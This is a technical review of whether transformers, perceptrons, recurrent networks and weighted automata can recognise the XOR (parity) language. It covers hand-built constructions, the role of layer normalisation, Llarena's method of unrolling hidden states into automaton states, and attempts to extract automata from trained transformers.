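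For the XOR language, two strings that differ in one bit must have scores with opposite signs. By the lemma, those scores are at most C/n apart, so both must lie within C/n of zero. This limits the size of the scores but not the accuracy, which depends only on their signs. The construction has perfect accuracy, with scores that shrink as 1/n², although the lemma would allow 1/n.

Hahn proved that transformers with hard attention, in which a head attends only to the position with the highest score, must misclassify some long strings in XOR. If we fix a small fraction of the bits in the right way, such a transformer's output depends on only a bounded number of the rest. For ordinary softmax attention, Hahn proved only a limit on cross-entropy and explained that an equally strong result on accuracy would settle a major open problem in computational complexity. It is therefore easy to read too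 much into the paper's conclusion that transformers cannot model periodic regular languages, a class that includes XOR. The paper also states that any transformer will make mistakes on long enough inputs, but this holds for softmax attention only if a mistake can mean too little confidence in a right answer.

Recurrent networks do not have this problem. Hahn notes that if a recurrent network stores the parity in its hidden state, flipping an input bit flips that state, no matter how long the string is.

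### Restoring confidence with layer normalisation

The construction so far leaves out layer normalisation. Chiang and Cholak add it in two steps, and the second removes the loss of confidence. For a vector x, layer normalisation computes

LN(x) = (x − mean(x)) / √(var(x) + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

The first step makes the normalisation harmless. Subtracting the mean would mix the nine quantities, so the new network stores each vector x together with its negative, −x. The vectors now have 18 entries and a mean of zero, so the subtraction has no effect. The division still rescales them, but this does not change the network's decision. The feedforward sublayers have no biases, so scaling their input by a positive number scales their output equally, and in the attention sublayers rescaling only changes the constant c. The scaling factor varies somewhat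 between positions because i/n does. The proof treats it as constant, but the variation is too small to reverse the sign of the score.

The second step adds a layer that erases everything except the score s, which it stores as the pair s and −s, with zeros in the other 16 entries. This vector has mean 0 and variance 2s²/18, so its standard deviation is |s|/3. If ε = 0, the normalisation divides s by |s|/3, which gives +3 or −3. Scores of −0.095 and −0.0000015 both become −3. The sigmoid of −3 is 0.047, so the network now rejects with a probability of about 95%, regardless of length. Doubling the output weight raises that to 99.75%, and a still larger weight brings the cross-entropy as close to zero as we like. The same extra layer works for any language that a transformer with ε = 0 recognises.

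Hahn's lemma requires every step within a position to be Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that the step enlarges differences by at most a constant factor. Layer normalisation with ε = 0 violates this requirement because it enlarges the difference between a slightly positive and a slightly negative score to 6, so the lemma no longer applies. Strobl and colleagues explain in their survey that the two papers only appear to contradict each other, because the version without normalisation is Lipschitz-continuous but has high cross-entropy, while the version with ε = 0 has low cross-entropy but is not Lipschitz-continuous.

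The original definition of layer normalisation did not include ε, but Chiang and Cholak know of no implementation that leaves it out. With any positive ε, the last normalisation can multiply the score by at most 1/√ε. For ε = 10⁻⁵, a common setting, that is a factor of about 316, which would raise a score of 0.0000015 to about 0.0005. The normalisation therefore delays the loss of confidence to longer lengths but does not prevent it. The construction also shows why implementations include ε. The score is exactly 0 at every position except CLS, so without ε the last normalisation divides zero by zero at those positions. The network's answer is unaffected only because no later step reads them.

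Later results suggest that the repair depends even more on this one setting. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) prove that a transformer with fixed weights can compute XOR only if its normalisation factor grows with the input length. In Chiang and Cholak's construction, the factor grows roughly as n². Kövér and colleagues prove that when ε is positive, a transformer can keep its scores a fixed distance from zero at all lengths only for functions that give every bit string the same answer.

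That last result also applies to the majority function, which Kövér and colleagues show that transformers learn reliably, so small scores on some strings cannot be enough to make a function hard to learn. Majority requires scores close to zero only on strings with nearly equal numbers of 0s and 1s, while XOR requires them on every long string.

### The test on strings of up to 1,000 bits

Chiang and Cholak also implemented the construction in PyTorch, and it correctly classified every string they tested, with lengths drawn from 1 to 1,000. They measured cross-entropy on 1,000 random strings at each length tested. Without layer normalisation, cross-entropy rose quickly towards 1 bit as length increased. With layer normalisation and a positive ε, it was lower but still grew towards 1 bit. With ε = 0, it did not depend on length.

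The proof covers every string but assumes exact arithmetic. The test adds evidence that rounding errors do not reverse the sign of the score at these lengths, even though scores for the longest strings are only about a millionth in size. The test is weaker evidence about unusual strings, because if the strings in the accuracy test were random, as they were in the cross-entropy test, nearly all those of 1,000 bits had between 450 and 550 ones.

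At much greater lengths, rounding must become a problem. Strobl and colleagues cite an argument by Merrill and Sabharwal that if each number has a fixed number of bits, attention cannot spread evenly over a long enough string, because every weight would round down to zero. The first layer of this construction relies on such an even spread. For the network to work at every length, its numbers need more bits as the string gets longer, and many theoretical papers assume a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the string's length.

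### Where the network keeps the count and the parity

The final vector at CLS contains both the count, as k/n in dimension 6, and its parity, as the sign of dimension 9. Residual connections preserve the count after the network has used it. After the first attention sublayer, every position has the total for the whole string. No position ever holds the count or the state for only the part of the string before it, so the network never acts like the two-state automaton.

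A probe could easily recover the count k if all the strings have the same length, because k is then proportional to dimension 6. If the lengths vary, the probe has to divide dimension 6 by dimension 7, which a linear classifier cannot do.

Finding the count at CLS would also show little about how the network uses it. Suppose the network is processing 101, and we change dimension 6 at CLS from 2/4 to 3/4 right after the first attention sublayer. The three ReLU units at CLS then output 2/4, 3/4 and 4/4, which still combine to 0. The mark stays at position 2 and the network still rejects. If we make the same change at all four positions, the mark moves to position 3 and the network accepts. A probe would find the count equally easily at every position, but in this example the copy at the marked position places the mark.

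Giving each quantity its own dimension is a convenience for the people who write and read the weights. In the version without layer normalisation, we could multiply every vector by any fixed invertible 9 × 9 matrix and adjust the weights to compensate. The outputs would be exactly the same, but each quantity could be spread over all nine dimensions. A linear probe could still find k/n, but someone inspecting single entries would probably miss it.

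The construction proves that a two-layer transformer can hold the count and its parity in separate dimensions and compute the parity from the count. It gives no reason to expect that a trained network would hold them there, or count at all. Chiang and Cholak could not train a transformer of the same depth to recognise the language, so they had no learned network to check for either quantity.

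## One method of reading hidden states, applied to constructed and learned networks

To include learned transformers in the comparison, Llarena added two languages that transformers do learn. Llarena then applied the same method of reading hidden states to every network, constructed or learned.

The OR language contains every string with at least one 1, and the AND language contains every string without a 0. As with XOR, the order of the symbols doesn't matter, and a two-state automaton recognises each language. The OR automaton moves from F to T at the first 1 and stays there. The AND automaton starts in T and moves permanently to F at the first 0.

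### Which networks learned which language

Llarena trained each network on all 8,191 binary strings of up to 12 bits, validated it on 100 strings of 13 to 18 bits, and tested it on 100 strings of 19 to 24 bits. A network passed only if every output was within one percentage point of the right answer. The learned networks had one layer and at most three hidden dimensions.

| Network | OR and AND | XOR |
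|---|---|---|
| Weighted automaton | learned | learned |
| Recurrent networks (simple, GRU and LSTM) | learned | learned |
| Multilayer perceptron | learned | constructed, for a fixed length |
| Convolutional network | learned | none |
| Transformer | learned | constructed |

GRUs and LSTMs are recurrent networks with gates that control how much of the old hidden state to keep. A convolutional network slides a small window along the string and applies the same weights at each position. Llarena's convolutional network used windows of two symbols and kept the largest value of each output. It failed to learn XOR, and Llarena knew of no way to construct one for XOR by hand. The constructed perceptron and transformer are the ones described in the previous sections.

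The test on longer strings is stricter for XOR than for the other two languages. Almost every random string of 19 or more bits contains both a 0 and a 1, so the right answer is nearly always "accept" for OR and "reject" for AND. Unless Llarena chose the test strings specially, the learned transformers passed OR and AND tests that a model could nearly pass by always giving the same answer.

### A reference automaton made of vectors and matrices

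For the comparison, Llarena wrote the two-state automaton in a form closer to a neural network. A weighted automaton stores its state as a vector. It has a start vector, an end vector and one matrix per symbol, and reading a symbol multiplies the state by that symbol's matrix. Balle, Panangaden and Precup (2015), in *A Canonical Form for Weighted Automata and Applications to Approximate Minimization*, write the output for a string x₁x₂…xₜ as

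start · A(x₁) · A(x₂) ⋯ A(xₜ) · end.

Llarena gives a hand-written version for XOR and one that gradient descent learned from the training strings:

| | Hand-written | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Start vector | (0, 1) | (0.670, −0.376) |
| End vector | (1, 0) | (0.640, 1.142) |
| Matrix for 0 | rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) | rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Matrix for 1 | rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) | rows (1.011, 0.061) and (−0.355, −1.011) |

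In the hand-written version, the first entry of the state stands for T and the second for F. The matrix for 0 is the identity, which changes nothing, and the matrix for 1 swaps the two entries. On 0101, the state starts at (0, 1) and becomes (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The product of the final state and the end vector is 0, so the automaton rejects.

The learned matrix for 1 does not look like a swap, but it has the same effect. Its square has 1.011 × 1.011 + 0.061 × (−0.355) = 1.0005 in both diagonal entries and 0 in the other two, which is the identity up to rounding. Two 1s therefore leave the state unchanged, as in the hand-written version. Llarena calls this a two-state switch.

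The outputs are also correct if we multiply in the order above. For the empty string, start · end is −0.0006. For the string 1, the start vector times the matrix is (0.811, 0.421), and multiplying that by the end vector gives 0.9997. Llarena's formula puts the end vector first and the start vector last, which gives 0.581 instead of 1 with the printed numbers. The mismatch doesn't show up with the hand-written matrix because that matrix is symmetric, so both orders give the same answer.

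Balle and colleagues cite a theorem that any two automata of the smallest possible size for the same function differ only by a change of coordinates. For some invertible matrix Q, each matrix A in one becomes Q⁻¹AQ in the other. If A² is the identity, then (Q⁻¹AQ)² = Q⁻¹A²Q is also the identity, so every exact two-state solution must pass Llarena's check. The match between the two matrices therefore confirms that training found a correct solution, but any correct solution of this size would have worked the same way.

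The number of states depends partly on how we write the outputs. Llarena notes that if they are +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, a weighted automaton for XOR needs only one dimension. It starts with the value 1 and multiplies it by −1 each time it reads a 1.

### Estimating the automaton from examples

Gradient descent served Llarena mainly as a check. The main reference automata came from spectral learning, which computes the vectors and matrices from a table of examples. The table is called a Hankel matrix. Its rows are beginnings of strings, its columns are endings, and each entry is the right answer for the combined string:

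| Beginning | Empty ending | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each row lists the right answers after that beginning. For XOR there are only two different rows, however many beginnings we add, because a row depends only on whether its beginning has an odd number of 1s. *A Maximum Matching Algorithm for Basis Selection in Spectral Learning* gives the general theorem behind this.

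By the theorem, a weighted automaton with n states can compute a function if and only if the function's Hankel matrix has rank at most n. For XOR, the rank is 2. That 2017 paper credits the theorem to Schützenberger, Carlyle and Paz, and Fliess.

A two-by-two block is enough to recover the automaton. With the empty string and 1 as both the beginnings and the endings, the block H has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Spectral learning splits H into a product P · S, where each row of P is the state after a beginning and each column of S is the effect of an ending. The simplest split sets P to the identity and S to H. The start vector is the row of P for the empty beginning, (1, 0), and the end vector is the column of S for the empty ending, (0, 1).

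To find the matrix A for the symbol 1, we fill in a second block with a 1 inserted between each beginning and ending. Its entries are the answers for 1, 11, 11 and 111, so its rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1). P · A · S must equal this block, so A is the inverse of H, which is again the swap matrix. The resulting automaton is the hand-written one with its two entries in the opposite order.

Other factorisations of H give the same automaton in other coordinates. Llarena factorised H into non-negative matrices because this gives more readable weights, and among equally accurate automata kept the one with the most weights close to 0, 1 or −1. The reference looks tidy partly because of this selection.

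### Recurrent networks visit more points than the automaton has states

On XOR, the state of a weighted automaton moves between exactly two points. The hidden states of the recurrent networks often occupied more than two points, but each lay on the correct side of the boundary between accepting and rejecting. When Llarena replaced the softmax at the output with a linear function, points with the same output fell on the same line. This is almost mathematically necessary, since a linear function of two variables is constant along lines.

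Llarena counts all points with the same output as one state. Under the stricter textbook criterion, two states are equivalent only if they also lead to the same answers after every possible continuation. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, applied this criterion to a 100-unit recurrent network trained on the parity of all strings of up to 10 bits, treating each distinct hidden vector as a state. Early in training, the states formed a tree with a separate branch for every string. States then merged until only finitely many were left, and at that point the network started to give correct answers at every length they tested, up to 10,000 bits.

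All 103,460 pairs of states that merged agreed on every continuation. The final automaton still had far more than two states, but a standard algorithm for removing redundant states reduced it to the two-state machine. The extra points in Llarena's recurrent networks may be redundant in the same way. Van Rossem and Saxe's network cannot be keeping an exact count of the 1s, because a finite set of states cannot represent a number that grows without limit. Llarena left checking the recurrent networks for counting to future work.

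### Unrolling a sum into a sequence of states

A feedforward network never has a state for just the first part of a string, so Llarena had to create one. The method, unrolling, has four steps:

1. Put a dummy token at the front of the string to supply a start state. In a transformer, the CLS token does this.
2. Find the first operation that combines information from different tokens. In the perceptrons and transformers it is a sum, and in the convolutional networks a maximum.
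3. Replace the final total with the running totals after each token.
4. Send each running total separately through the rest of the network and record the output.

In the constructed XOR perceptron, the sum is the one that gives every hidden unit the number of 1s. For four bits and the string 0101, unrolling gives:

| Symbols included | Running count | Hidden layer | Output | State of the automaton |
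|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0000 | 0 | F |
| 0 | 0 | 0000 | 0 | F |
| 01 | 1 | 1000 | 1 | T |
| 010 | 1 | 1000 | 1 | T |
| 0101 | 2 | 1100 | 0 | F |

Llarena draws these results as two levels, with the counts below and the outputs above. The lower level moves along a line as the count grows, and the upper level switches between two points, as the automaton does. Learned OR perceptrons showed a similar structure, with counts of 1s on the lower level, and so did learned AND perceptrons, with counts of 0s. In the convolutional networks, the lower level only loosely followed the counts.

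The upper level is less informative than it looks. Leaving the last two bits out of the sum has the same effect as setting them to 0, so the row for 01 is the network's ordinary pass on 0100. Any perceptron that answers correctly on all four-bit strings will therefore trace the automaton when we unroll it, whatever its hidden units do. One of the two-bit networks described earlier used one hidden unit for 01 and another for 10, and did not count. It still outputs 0, 1 and 0 when we unroll it on 11.

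A counter and a non-counter would differ at the lower level, but that level has a different weakness for the learned perceptrons. These networks add up one vector per symbol, so the total grows with the number of 1s and 0s even if the weights are random, and training only has to place the boundary between accepting and rejecting.

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) shows why an untrained network is a useful control. X trained small transformers on sequences from a random process with four hidden states, sorted the transformers' internal vectors into four clusters, and compared the moves between clusters with the true moves between states. When the symbols made the states easy to tell apart, the mismatch was 0.114 for trained transformers and 0.120 for untrained ones, compared with 0.379 for shuffled labels. Training helped when the symbols were less informative, with a mismatch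 of 0.221 for trained transformers and 0.271 for untrained ones.

X also reports interventions that replace an internal vector with the average of a cluster. In both of those settings, this moved the output towards the right prediction for that cluster's state, while using the average of a wrong cluster did not. Llarena's study has no untrained networks and no interventions of this kind.

### The constructed XOR transformer

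In the transformers, Llarena unrolled the first attention step. Its output is a weighted sum of values, Σ αⱼvⱼ, and this sum also has running totals. Each running total goes through the remaining layers with a full copy of the string's embeddings, as if it were the attention step's complete output.

Chiang and Cholak's first layer gives every position the same weight, 1/n. On 0101, where n is 5 with the CLS token, the steps are:

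| Tokens included | Stored count (k/n) | Marked position | Sign of the score | State of the automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLS | 0 | 0 | − | F |
| CLS, 0 | 0 | 0 | − | F |
| CLS, 0, 1 | 1/5 | 1 | + | T |
| CLS, 0, 1, 0 | 1/5 | 1 | + | T |
| CLS, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2/5 | 2 | − | F |

Llarena found this pattern on 01, 0101 and 01010101, with counts at the lower level and the automaton at the upper one. Here too, the result follows from the network's correctness. The attention weights do not depend on the symbols, and a 0 adds nothing to the stored count, so leaving out later tokens again has the same effect as replacing their 1s with 0s. Chiang and Cholak's proof also covers the resulting strings.

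The two output points moved closer together on longer strings, which is the loss of confidence that Chiang and Cholak describe. Llarena countered it without layer normalisation, by multiplying the final score by a large constant such as 10⁶. That is more than enough for strings of 24 bits, but confidence still falls as strings get longer. At 999 bits, Chiang and Cholak's score of 0.0000015 becomes about 1.5, or a probability of 0.82. At 9,999 bits, the probability falls to about 0.504.

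### The learned OR and AND transformers

Unrolling did not work directly on the learned transformers. The running totals looked like counts, but the outputs did not trace the automaton. Llarena attributes this to the residual connection, which adds each token's embedding to the attention output. The embeddings and the running totals had different scales, and adding them disrupted the later steps.

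To fix this, Llarena replaced the ordinary sum, embedding + attention output, with

100 × embedding − 0.1 × attention output.

Llarena found these multipliers by trial and error, and with them the automaton appeared. They reduce the attention output, relative to the embedding, to a thousandth of what it was in the trained network, and the minus sign reverses its direction. For OR, the output has to change only once, at the first 1, which is fairly easy to achieve by adjusting two numbers. The resulting picture is therefore weak evidence about what the original network does.

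A second experiment supports Llarena's explanation better. Llarena retrained the same transformers without the residual connection around attention, and unrolling the retrained networks showed the automaton without rescaling. Learned transformers can therefore show the automaton without multipliers, although these networks differ from the ones that needed them.

Llarena also concludes that the learned OR transformer counts 1s, but its attention weights suggest otherwise. These are the weights at the CLS position:

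| String | Weight on each 1 | Weight on each other token | Running total over the 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0001 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0101 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50, 1 |
| 0111 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33, 0.67, 1 |
| 0000 | no 1s | 0.20 | none |

The running total rises at each 1 in the string and always ends at a value of 1, so it records the fraction of the string's 1s seen so far, not their number.

The values that these weights multiply seem to be the same for every 1. Llarena lists two hidden dimensions for this transformer, which normalises each embedding before attention. Subtracting the mean from two entries leaves a number and its negative, and dividing by the standard deviation turns them into +1 and −1, apart from the effect of the small constant ε. Each token therefore becomes one of only two vectors, and the attention weights suggest that the 1s share one while the 0s and CLS share the other. Averaging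 identical vectors gives the same result for one 1 as for four, so in an ordinary pass the attention output at CLS depends on whether the string contains a 1, but not on how many it contains. The apparent count arises only when someone adds up the average term by term.

The learned network's running totals, unlike those of the constructed networks, do not match the results of an ordinary pass on a shorter or padded string. For example, the total weight after the first 1 of 0101 is 0.50, but in an ordinary pass on 0100 the network gives the only 1 a weight of 1.

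### Constructed against learned, or XOR against OR

The learned transformers needed rescaling and the constructed one did not, which is the clearest contrast in the study. Llarena attributes this to the construction keeping embeddings and counts in different dimensions, so that adding one does not change the other. Mixing the nine dimensions with an invertible matrix, as described earlier, would not change this, because later steps could still read the counts without reading the embeddings. The learned OR transformer had only two dimensions for everything, too few to separate embeddings and counts in this way.

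It is tempting to treat this as a difference between constructed and learned networks in general. But no transformer in the study was constructed for OR or AND, none with the standard output learned XOR, and the two groups differ in several other ways:

| | Learned OR transformer | Constructed XOR transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 1 | 2 |
| Heads per layer | 1 | 2 |
| Hidden dimensions | 2 | 9 |
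| Layer normalisation | yes | no |
| First-layer attention | depends on the symbols | equal everywhere |
| Rescaling | 100 and −0.1 | none |

Any of these could matter, and the retraining experiment shows that a change of architecture removes the need for rescaling in a learned network. A hand-built OR transformer would help to separate the explanations and would be easy to make. Chiang and Cholak's first attention head already provides k/n and 1/n, and k/n − 1/(2n) is positive exactly when the string has at least one 1. With the same layout as the XOR network, the OR network should need no rescaling either. Compressing it into two dimensions and adding layer normalisation would then show the effect of the architecture without any training.

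### Networks that multiply instead of adding

Llarena got a perceptron and a transformer to learn XOR by changing how they combine tokens. The perceptron multiplied its per-symbol vectors entry by entry instead of adding them. The transformer multiplied the final vectors of all positions instead of using only the CLS vector.

Multiplying together a 1 for each 0 in the string and a −1 for each 1 gives +1 for an even number of 1s and −1 for an odd number. This is the one-dimensional weighted automaton. On 0101, starting from 1, its running products are 1, 1, −1, −1 and 1, so unrolling would show the two states directly, with no underlying count. A feedforward network can therefore recognise XOR without counting.

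Llarena mentions these experiments only in notes and does not show the trained weights, so we can't be certain that the networks used this solution. The perceptron's published equations apply a ReLU before combining the tokens, which would turn a factor of −1 into 0. Either the trained perceptron differed from these equations, or it found a less direct solution.

The network is also a doubtful example of a transformer that learned XOR, because it learned the task just as well when Llarena removed both its attention and its feedforward sublayer. The multiplication at the end computed XOR, and the rest of the network served as an oversized table of embeddings. Llarena takes the success of multiplication as a hint that the ordinary versions fail because XOR is non-linear, not because of the training scheme.

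### Explaining by states or by neurons

Llarena's larger aim is to explain networks through the abstract states they pass through, without assigning meanings to single neurons or tracing circuits. In a post about the study, Llarena reports a strong belief that the best causal explanation of a network is a series of steps in a well-understood model of computation. The same automaton can then describe networks with very different parts, and each step explains how the network got from one state to the next.

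Llarena also suspects that some neurons appear to have particular roles because of patterns in the data. Pixels in the middle of a television screen may correlate with faces because of how people film programmes, but the pixels are not specialised for faces. Still, Llarena accepts that a complete theory would have to explain why neurons and circuits seem to have special roles.

The learned weighted automaton is the best example in favour of this view. Its two states are the points (0.670, −0.376) and (0.811, 0.421). Squaring its matrix shows, in any coordinates, that the automaton is a switch, which would be hard to guess from the entry 0.061.

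The states are very weak evidence of how a network works, since the bit-flipping and counting programs described earlier both agree with the same automaton. Llarena concedes that finding out which program a network implements will take more detailed research. A further problem for feedforward networks is that the sequence of states comes from unrolling and never occurs in an ordinary pass.

The method so far covers only languages that a finite-state automaton can recognise, and the number of parameters is also a practical limit. A weighted automaton with k states and V symbols has Vk² + 2k parameters, which is 12 for XOR. With 1,000 states and 50,000 symbols, about the vocabulary of a small language model, it would have about 50 billion.

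### Extracting automata from trained transformers

Other researchers start from a trained transformer and try to recover an automaton without assuming which one it will be. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) describes the results as mixed. Most attempts build on the L* algorithm, which learns an automaton by querying a teacher, in this case the network. It tests whether the network accepts particular strings, builds the smallest automaton that fits the results, and then checks whether that automaton matches the network. If not, it receives a counterexample and repeats the process.

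Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, trained a recurrent network to imitate a BERT-type transformer and then extracted an automaton from the imitation. They acknowledge that the state transitions are a "simulation", because the transformer reads the whole string at once. On XOR, their transformer was right 50.13% of the time, and the automaton agreed with it on 99.63% of strings. This high agreement may not mean the extraction succeeded, because a one-state automaton would do as well if the transformer gave nearly every string the same answer. The recurrent network agreed with the transformer only 49.94% of the time, so it is hard to see how an automaton extracted from it could reflect any real structure in the transformer.

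Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, object that an automaton obtained in this way describes the imitation. They work with the transformer directly and take its vector just before the output layer as the state. A transformer has no step that turns one state into the next, but it maps every string to a vector, so they run it on each prefix of a string and compare the vectors. These states come from ordinary forward passes, unlike Llarena's running totals for the learned transformers.

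They trained one-layer transformers on strings of 32 bits and tested them on strings of 100. Three transformers learned each language, with the automaton's state as the target at every position. In a second experiment, the training strings were all ones that the language accepts. The table gives averages over the last ten positions of the test strings, for XOR and for the language of strings that contain only 1s:

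| Language | Training strings | Transformer's accuracy | Automaton's agreement with the transformer | Runs that returned the correct automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1s | accepted and rejected | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3 of 3 |
| Only 1s | accepted only | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0 of 3 |
| XOR | accepted and rejected | 0.458 | 0.496 | 2 of 3 |
| XOR | accepted only | 0.471 | 0.517 | 2 of 3 |

Extraction was most useful in the second row, where the transformers had learned the wrong language and the extracted automata reproduced their behaviour exactly. The automata lacked the dead state, from which no continuation can lead to acceptance. Accepted strings never reach that state, so transformers trained only on accepted strings have no examples of it.

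A common score can miss this error. In some studies, a transformer predicts which symbols may come next, and the score counts a string as rejected as soon as one of its symbols is predicted to be invalid. For example, in the language of strings that repeat 01, the string 101 is invalid from its first symbol, so the score doesn't count anything after it. A network that continues as if there had been no error, and would accept after the final 1, still gets a perfect score. Adriaensen and Maene conclude that a transformer can score perfectly on this measure and still have learned a different language.

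XOR has no dead state, since adding a single 1 turns any rejected string into an accepted one, but extraction can mislead in a different way. In two of three runs, L* extracted the correct two-state automaton from transformers that had not learned the language. These transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average and were no better than chance at the end of long strings. L* had compared the automaton with the transformers only on shorter strings, where they agreed.

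## Other hand-built transformers for the same language

Chiang and Cholak's network compares the count of 1s with every position and marks the match. Later designs avoid some of its unusual ingredients, and their hidden states hold different quantities in different places. According to *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, each earlier design has at least one of four impractical features: a positional encoding that depends on the input length, hard attention, layer normalisation with ε = 0, or a structure that does not work under a causal mask. A causal mask lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions, as in models that generate text. Chiang and Cholak's network fails under this mask because CLS comes first and could attend only to itself.

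### Comparing reciprocals

*A completely uniform transformer for parity* presents a three-layer network whose weight matrices and positional encoding no longer change with the input length n. Each layer has one head, and the network uses no mask or layer normalisation. It also has no CLS token, so n is now the number of bits, positions run from 1 to n, and the output is read from position 1.

The network still needs the length, which it gets by averaging. For any function f, the encoding p(i) = i·f(i) − (i − 1)·f(i − 1) averages to f(n) over the first n positions, because the other terms cancel. For f(n) = ln n, the first three values are 0, 1.386 and 1.910, and their average is 1.099, which is ln 3. A head that attends equally to all positions therefore outputs ln n at every position, even though no position's encoding depends on n.

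This trick cannot supply Chiang and Cholak's i/n. That number is the product of i, which comes from the encoding, and 1/n, which comes from the head, and a ReLU network of fixed size cannot multiply two inputs exactly at every length. The second layer avoids the product by putting the count in another form. Its attention weights are in the ratio of 1 for each 1 to α/n for each 0, where α is 1/100. The average of the bits is then

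γ = k / (k + (n − k)·α/n) = 1 / (1 + α/k − α/n).

Because α is small, 1 − γ is close to α/k − α/n. The length now appears in a separate term that the network can subtract, and position i can compare the rest with α/i from its own encoding. The feedforward sublayer computes a score,

aᵢ = −|γ − 1 + (α/i − α/n) − (α²/i² + α²/n²)|,

in which the squared terms make the approximation more accurate. The score is highest at i = k.

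The third layer multiplies these scores by a large number that depends on n, attends accordingly, and averages (−1)ⁱ. Nearly all the attention falls on position k, so the result is close to (−1)ᵏ. For 101, with k = 2 and a multiplier of 2,000:

| Position | α/i − α/n | Score aᵢ | Attention weight | (−1)ⁱ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00667 | −0.00489 | 0.0001 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.00167 | −0.00003 | 0.965 | +1 |
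| 3 | 0 | −0.00169 | 0.035 | −1 |

Here 1 − γ is 0.00166, which matches position 2. The average is 0.93, so the count is even, and the network accepts the string because the paper's convention is to accept strings with an even count.

A string without 1s has no matching position, since there is no position 0. To handle this case, the network also computes 1/(2n) − k/n, which is positive only when k = 0, and outputs the larger of the two numbers. The drawback is that on a string with a single 1, the output is −1/(2n), which again shrinks with length. But on a typical long string, the output is near +1 for an even number of 1s and near −½ for an odd number.

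Hahn's lemma does not rule this out, because it assumes bounded embeddings and the multiplier grows with n. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* points out that the 2025 paper put no limit on that growth. However, the inequalities in the 2025 proof imply a limit, because the top score leads every other by roughly α/n² or more, so a multiplier that grows like n² ln n is enough.

### Four layers, with or without a mask

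The construction in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* also ends by attending to position k and averaging (−1)ⁱ. It uses softmax attention, no layer normalisation, and a positional encoding that depends only on i and grows no faster than a polynomial. The network gives its answer at the last position, whose index is n, so the encoding can supply ln n there directly and the network works with or without a causal mask.

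1. The feedforward sublayer of the first layer splits the string into M strings, where M is a fixed even number. String r keeps the bits at positions that leave remainder r when divided by M, has 0s elsewhere, and gets an extra 1 at position r + 1. The M extra 1s leave the overall parity unchanged and ensure that no string is without a 1. The split also keeps the number of 1s in each string small compared with n, which the later steps require.
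2. In the second layer, one head per string computes 10/(1 + ρ), where ρ = α/k − α/n and k is now the number of 1s in that string. This is ten times the γ of the 2025 design.
3. The third layer uses this number as an exponent. It gives position i a weight proportional to i^γ, by setting the attention score to γ ln i, and averages i¹⁰. The result is approximately n¹⁰ · (11 + ρ)/(21 + 11ρ).
4. The fourth layer attends to position k of each string and averages (−1)ⁱ. Its feedforward sublayer then combines the M results, each close to +1 or −1, into the parity of the whole string.

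The third step is needed because softmax never puts all its attention on one position. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built components that Llarena helped to write, shows that if the top score among n positions leads by g, the softmax weights differ from all-or-nothing weights by at most 2n·e^(−g) in total. For 1,000 positions and a lead of 10, that is 0.09. The lead has to grow with the length, but a feedforward sublayer cannot multiply ρ by a power of n. Averaging i¹⁰ has that effect and gives the top score in the fourth layer a lead of order n⁶.

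According to the paper, the polynomial bound makes it possible to implement the network at practical lengths. Rounding may still be a problem, because the fourth layer depends on small differences between very large numbers. At position 1,000, i¹⁰ is 10³⁰, which is within the range of 32-bit floating-point numbers, but they keep only about seven significant digits, so the layer could pick the wrong position.

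This network stores the total number of 1s as M partial counts, each in the form of a reciprocal, so a probe would have to combine them to recover the total. The match exists only in the attention weights, and the network does not write a mark at position k.

With a causal mask, the network's final vector at each position j also gives the parity of the first j bits, which is not true of Chiang and Cholak's network. This works because position j has the same encoding, and can attend to the same positions, as it would if the string ended there. Very short prefixes may be exceptions, because the proof assumes a large enough n. Reading the positions from left to right gives the automaton's states F and T in an ordinary pass, without Llarena's unrolling. However, each position counts from the beginning of the string instead of computing its state from the previous one.

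### Shorter designs with hard attention

Hahn's proof that hard attention fails on XOR covers heads that attend to exactly one position. *The Transformer Cookbook* also describes average-hard attention, which divides attention equally among all positions tied for the top score. If every score is equal, such a head averages over the whole string and can count.

With this kind of attention, two layers and a length-independent encoding are enough. Chiang and Cholak's first layer supplies k/n and 1/n. One of the cookbook's lookup methods combines these with the positional features 2j and −j² to give position j the score (2kj − j²)/n, which is highest at j = k. For 101 with its CLS token, the scores at positions 0 to 3 are 0, 3/4, 1 and 3/4. The head attends only to position 2 and reads (−1)² = 1, which indicates an even count. This network doesn't need a mark at position k or a reciprocal.

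*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* mentions another two-layer design that has no positional encoding apart from a special start token and works with a causal mask. It relies on hard attention and on layer normalisation with ε = 0, which standard gradient training cannot use. The cookbook shows that such normalisation turns the pairs (x, 1) and (x/n, 1/n) into the same vector, whose direction encodes x. A network can therefore store a count as a direction and recover it from averages without knowing n.

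### Why one layer is not enough

The 2025 paper left open whether a single layer could recognise the language. Existing methods for proving that one layer is not enough did not work on XOR. One method is to divide the bits between two people and measure how much they must tell each other to find the answer. For XOR, one person only has to report the parity of their half, which takes a single bit.

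*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* settled the question with the average-sensitivity argument described earlier. Its first version covered only one head, and a later version covers any fixed number of heads. To show that one layer has low average sensitivity, the proof fixes the last bit, whose position supplies the query. Each remaining bit then contributes its own term to the numerator and denominator of a softmax average, so every head outputs a ratio of two sums. The feedforward sublayer and the output layer have a fixed size, so the answer depends only on the signs of a fixed number of bounded-degree polynomials in the bits. Flipping a bit can therefore change the answer only if it changes one of those signs.

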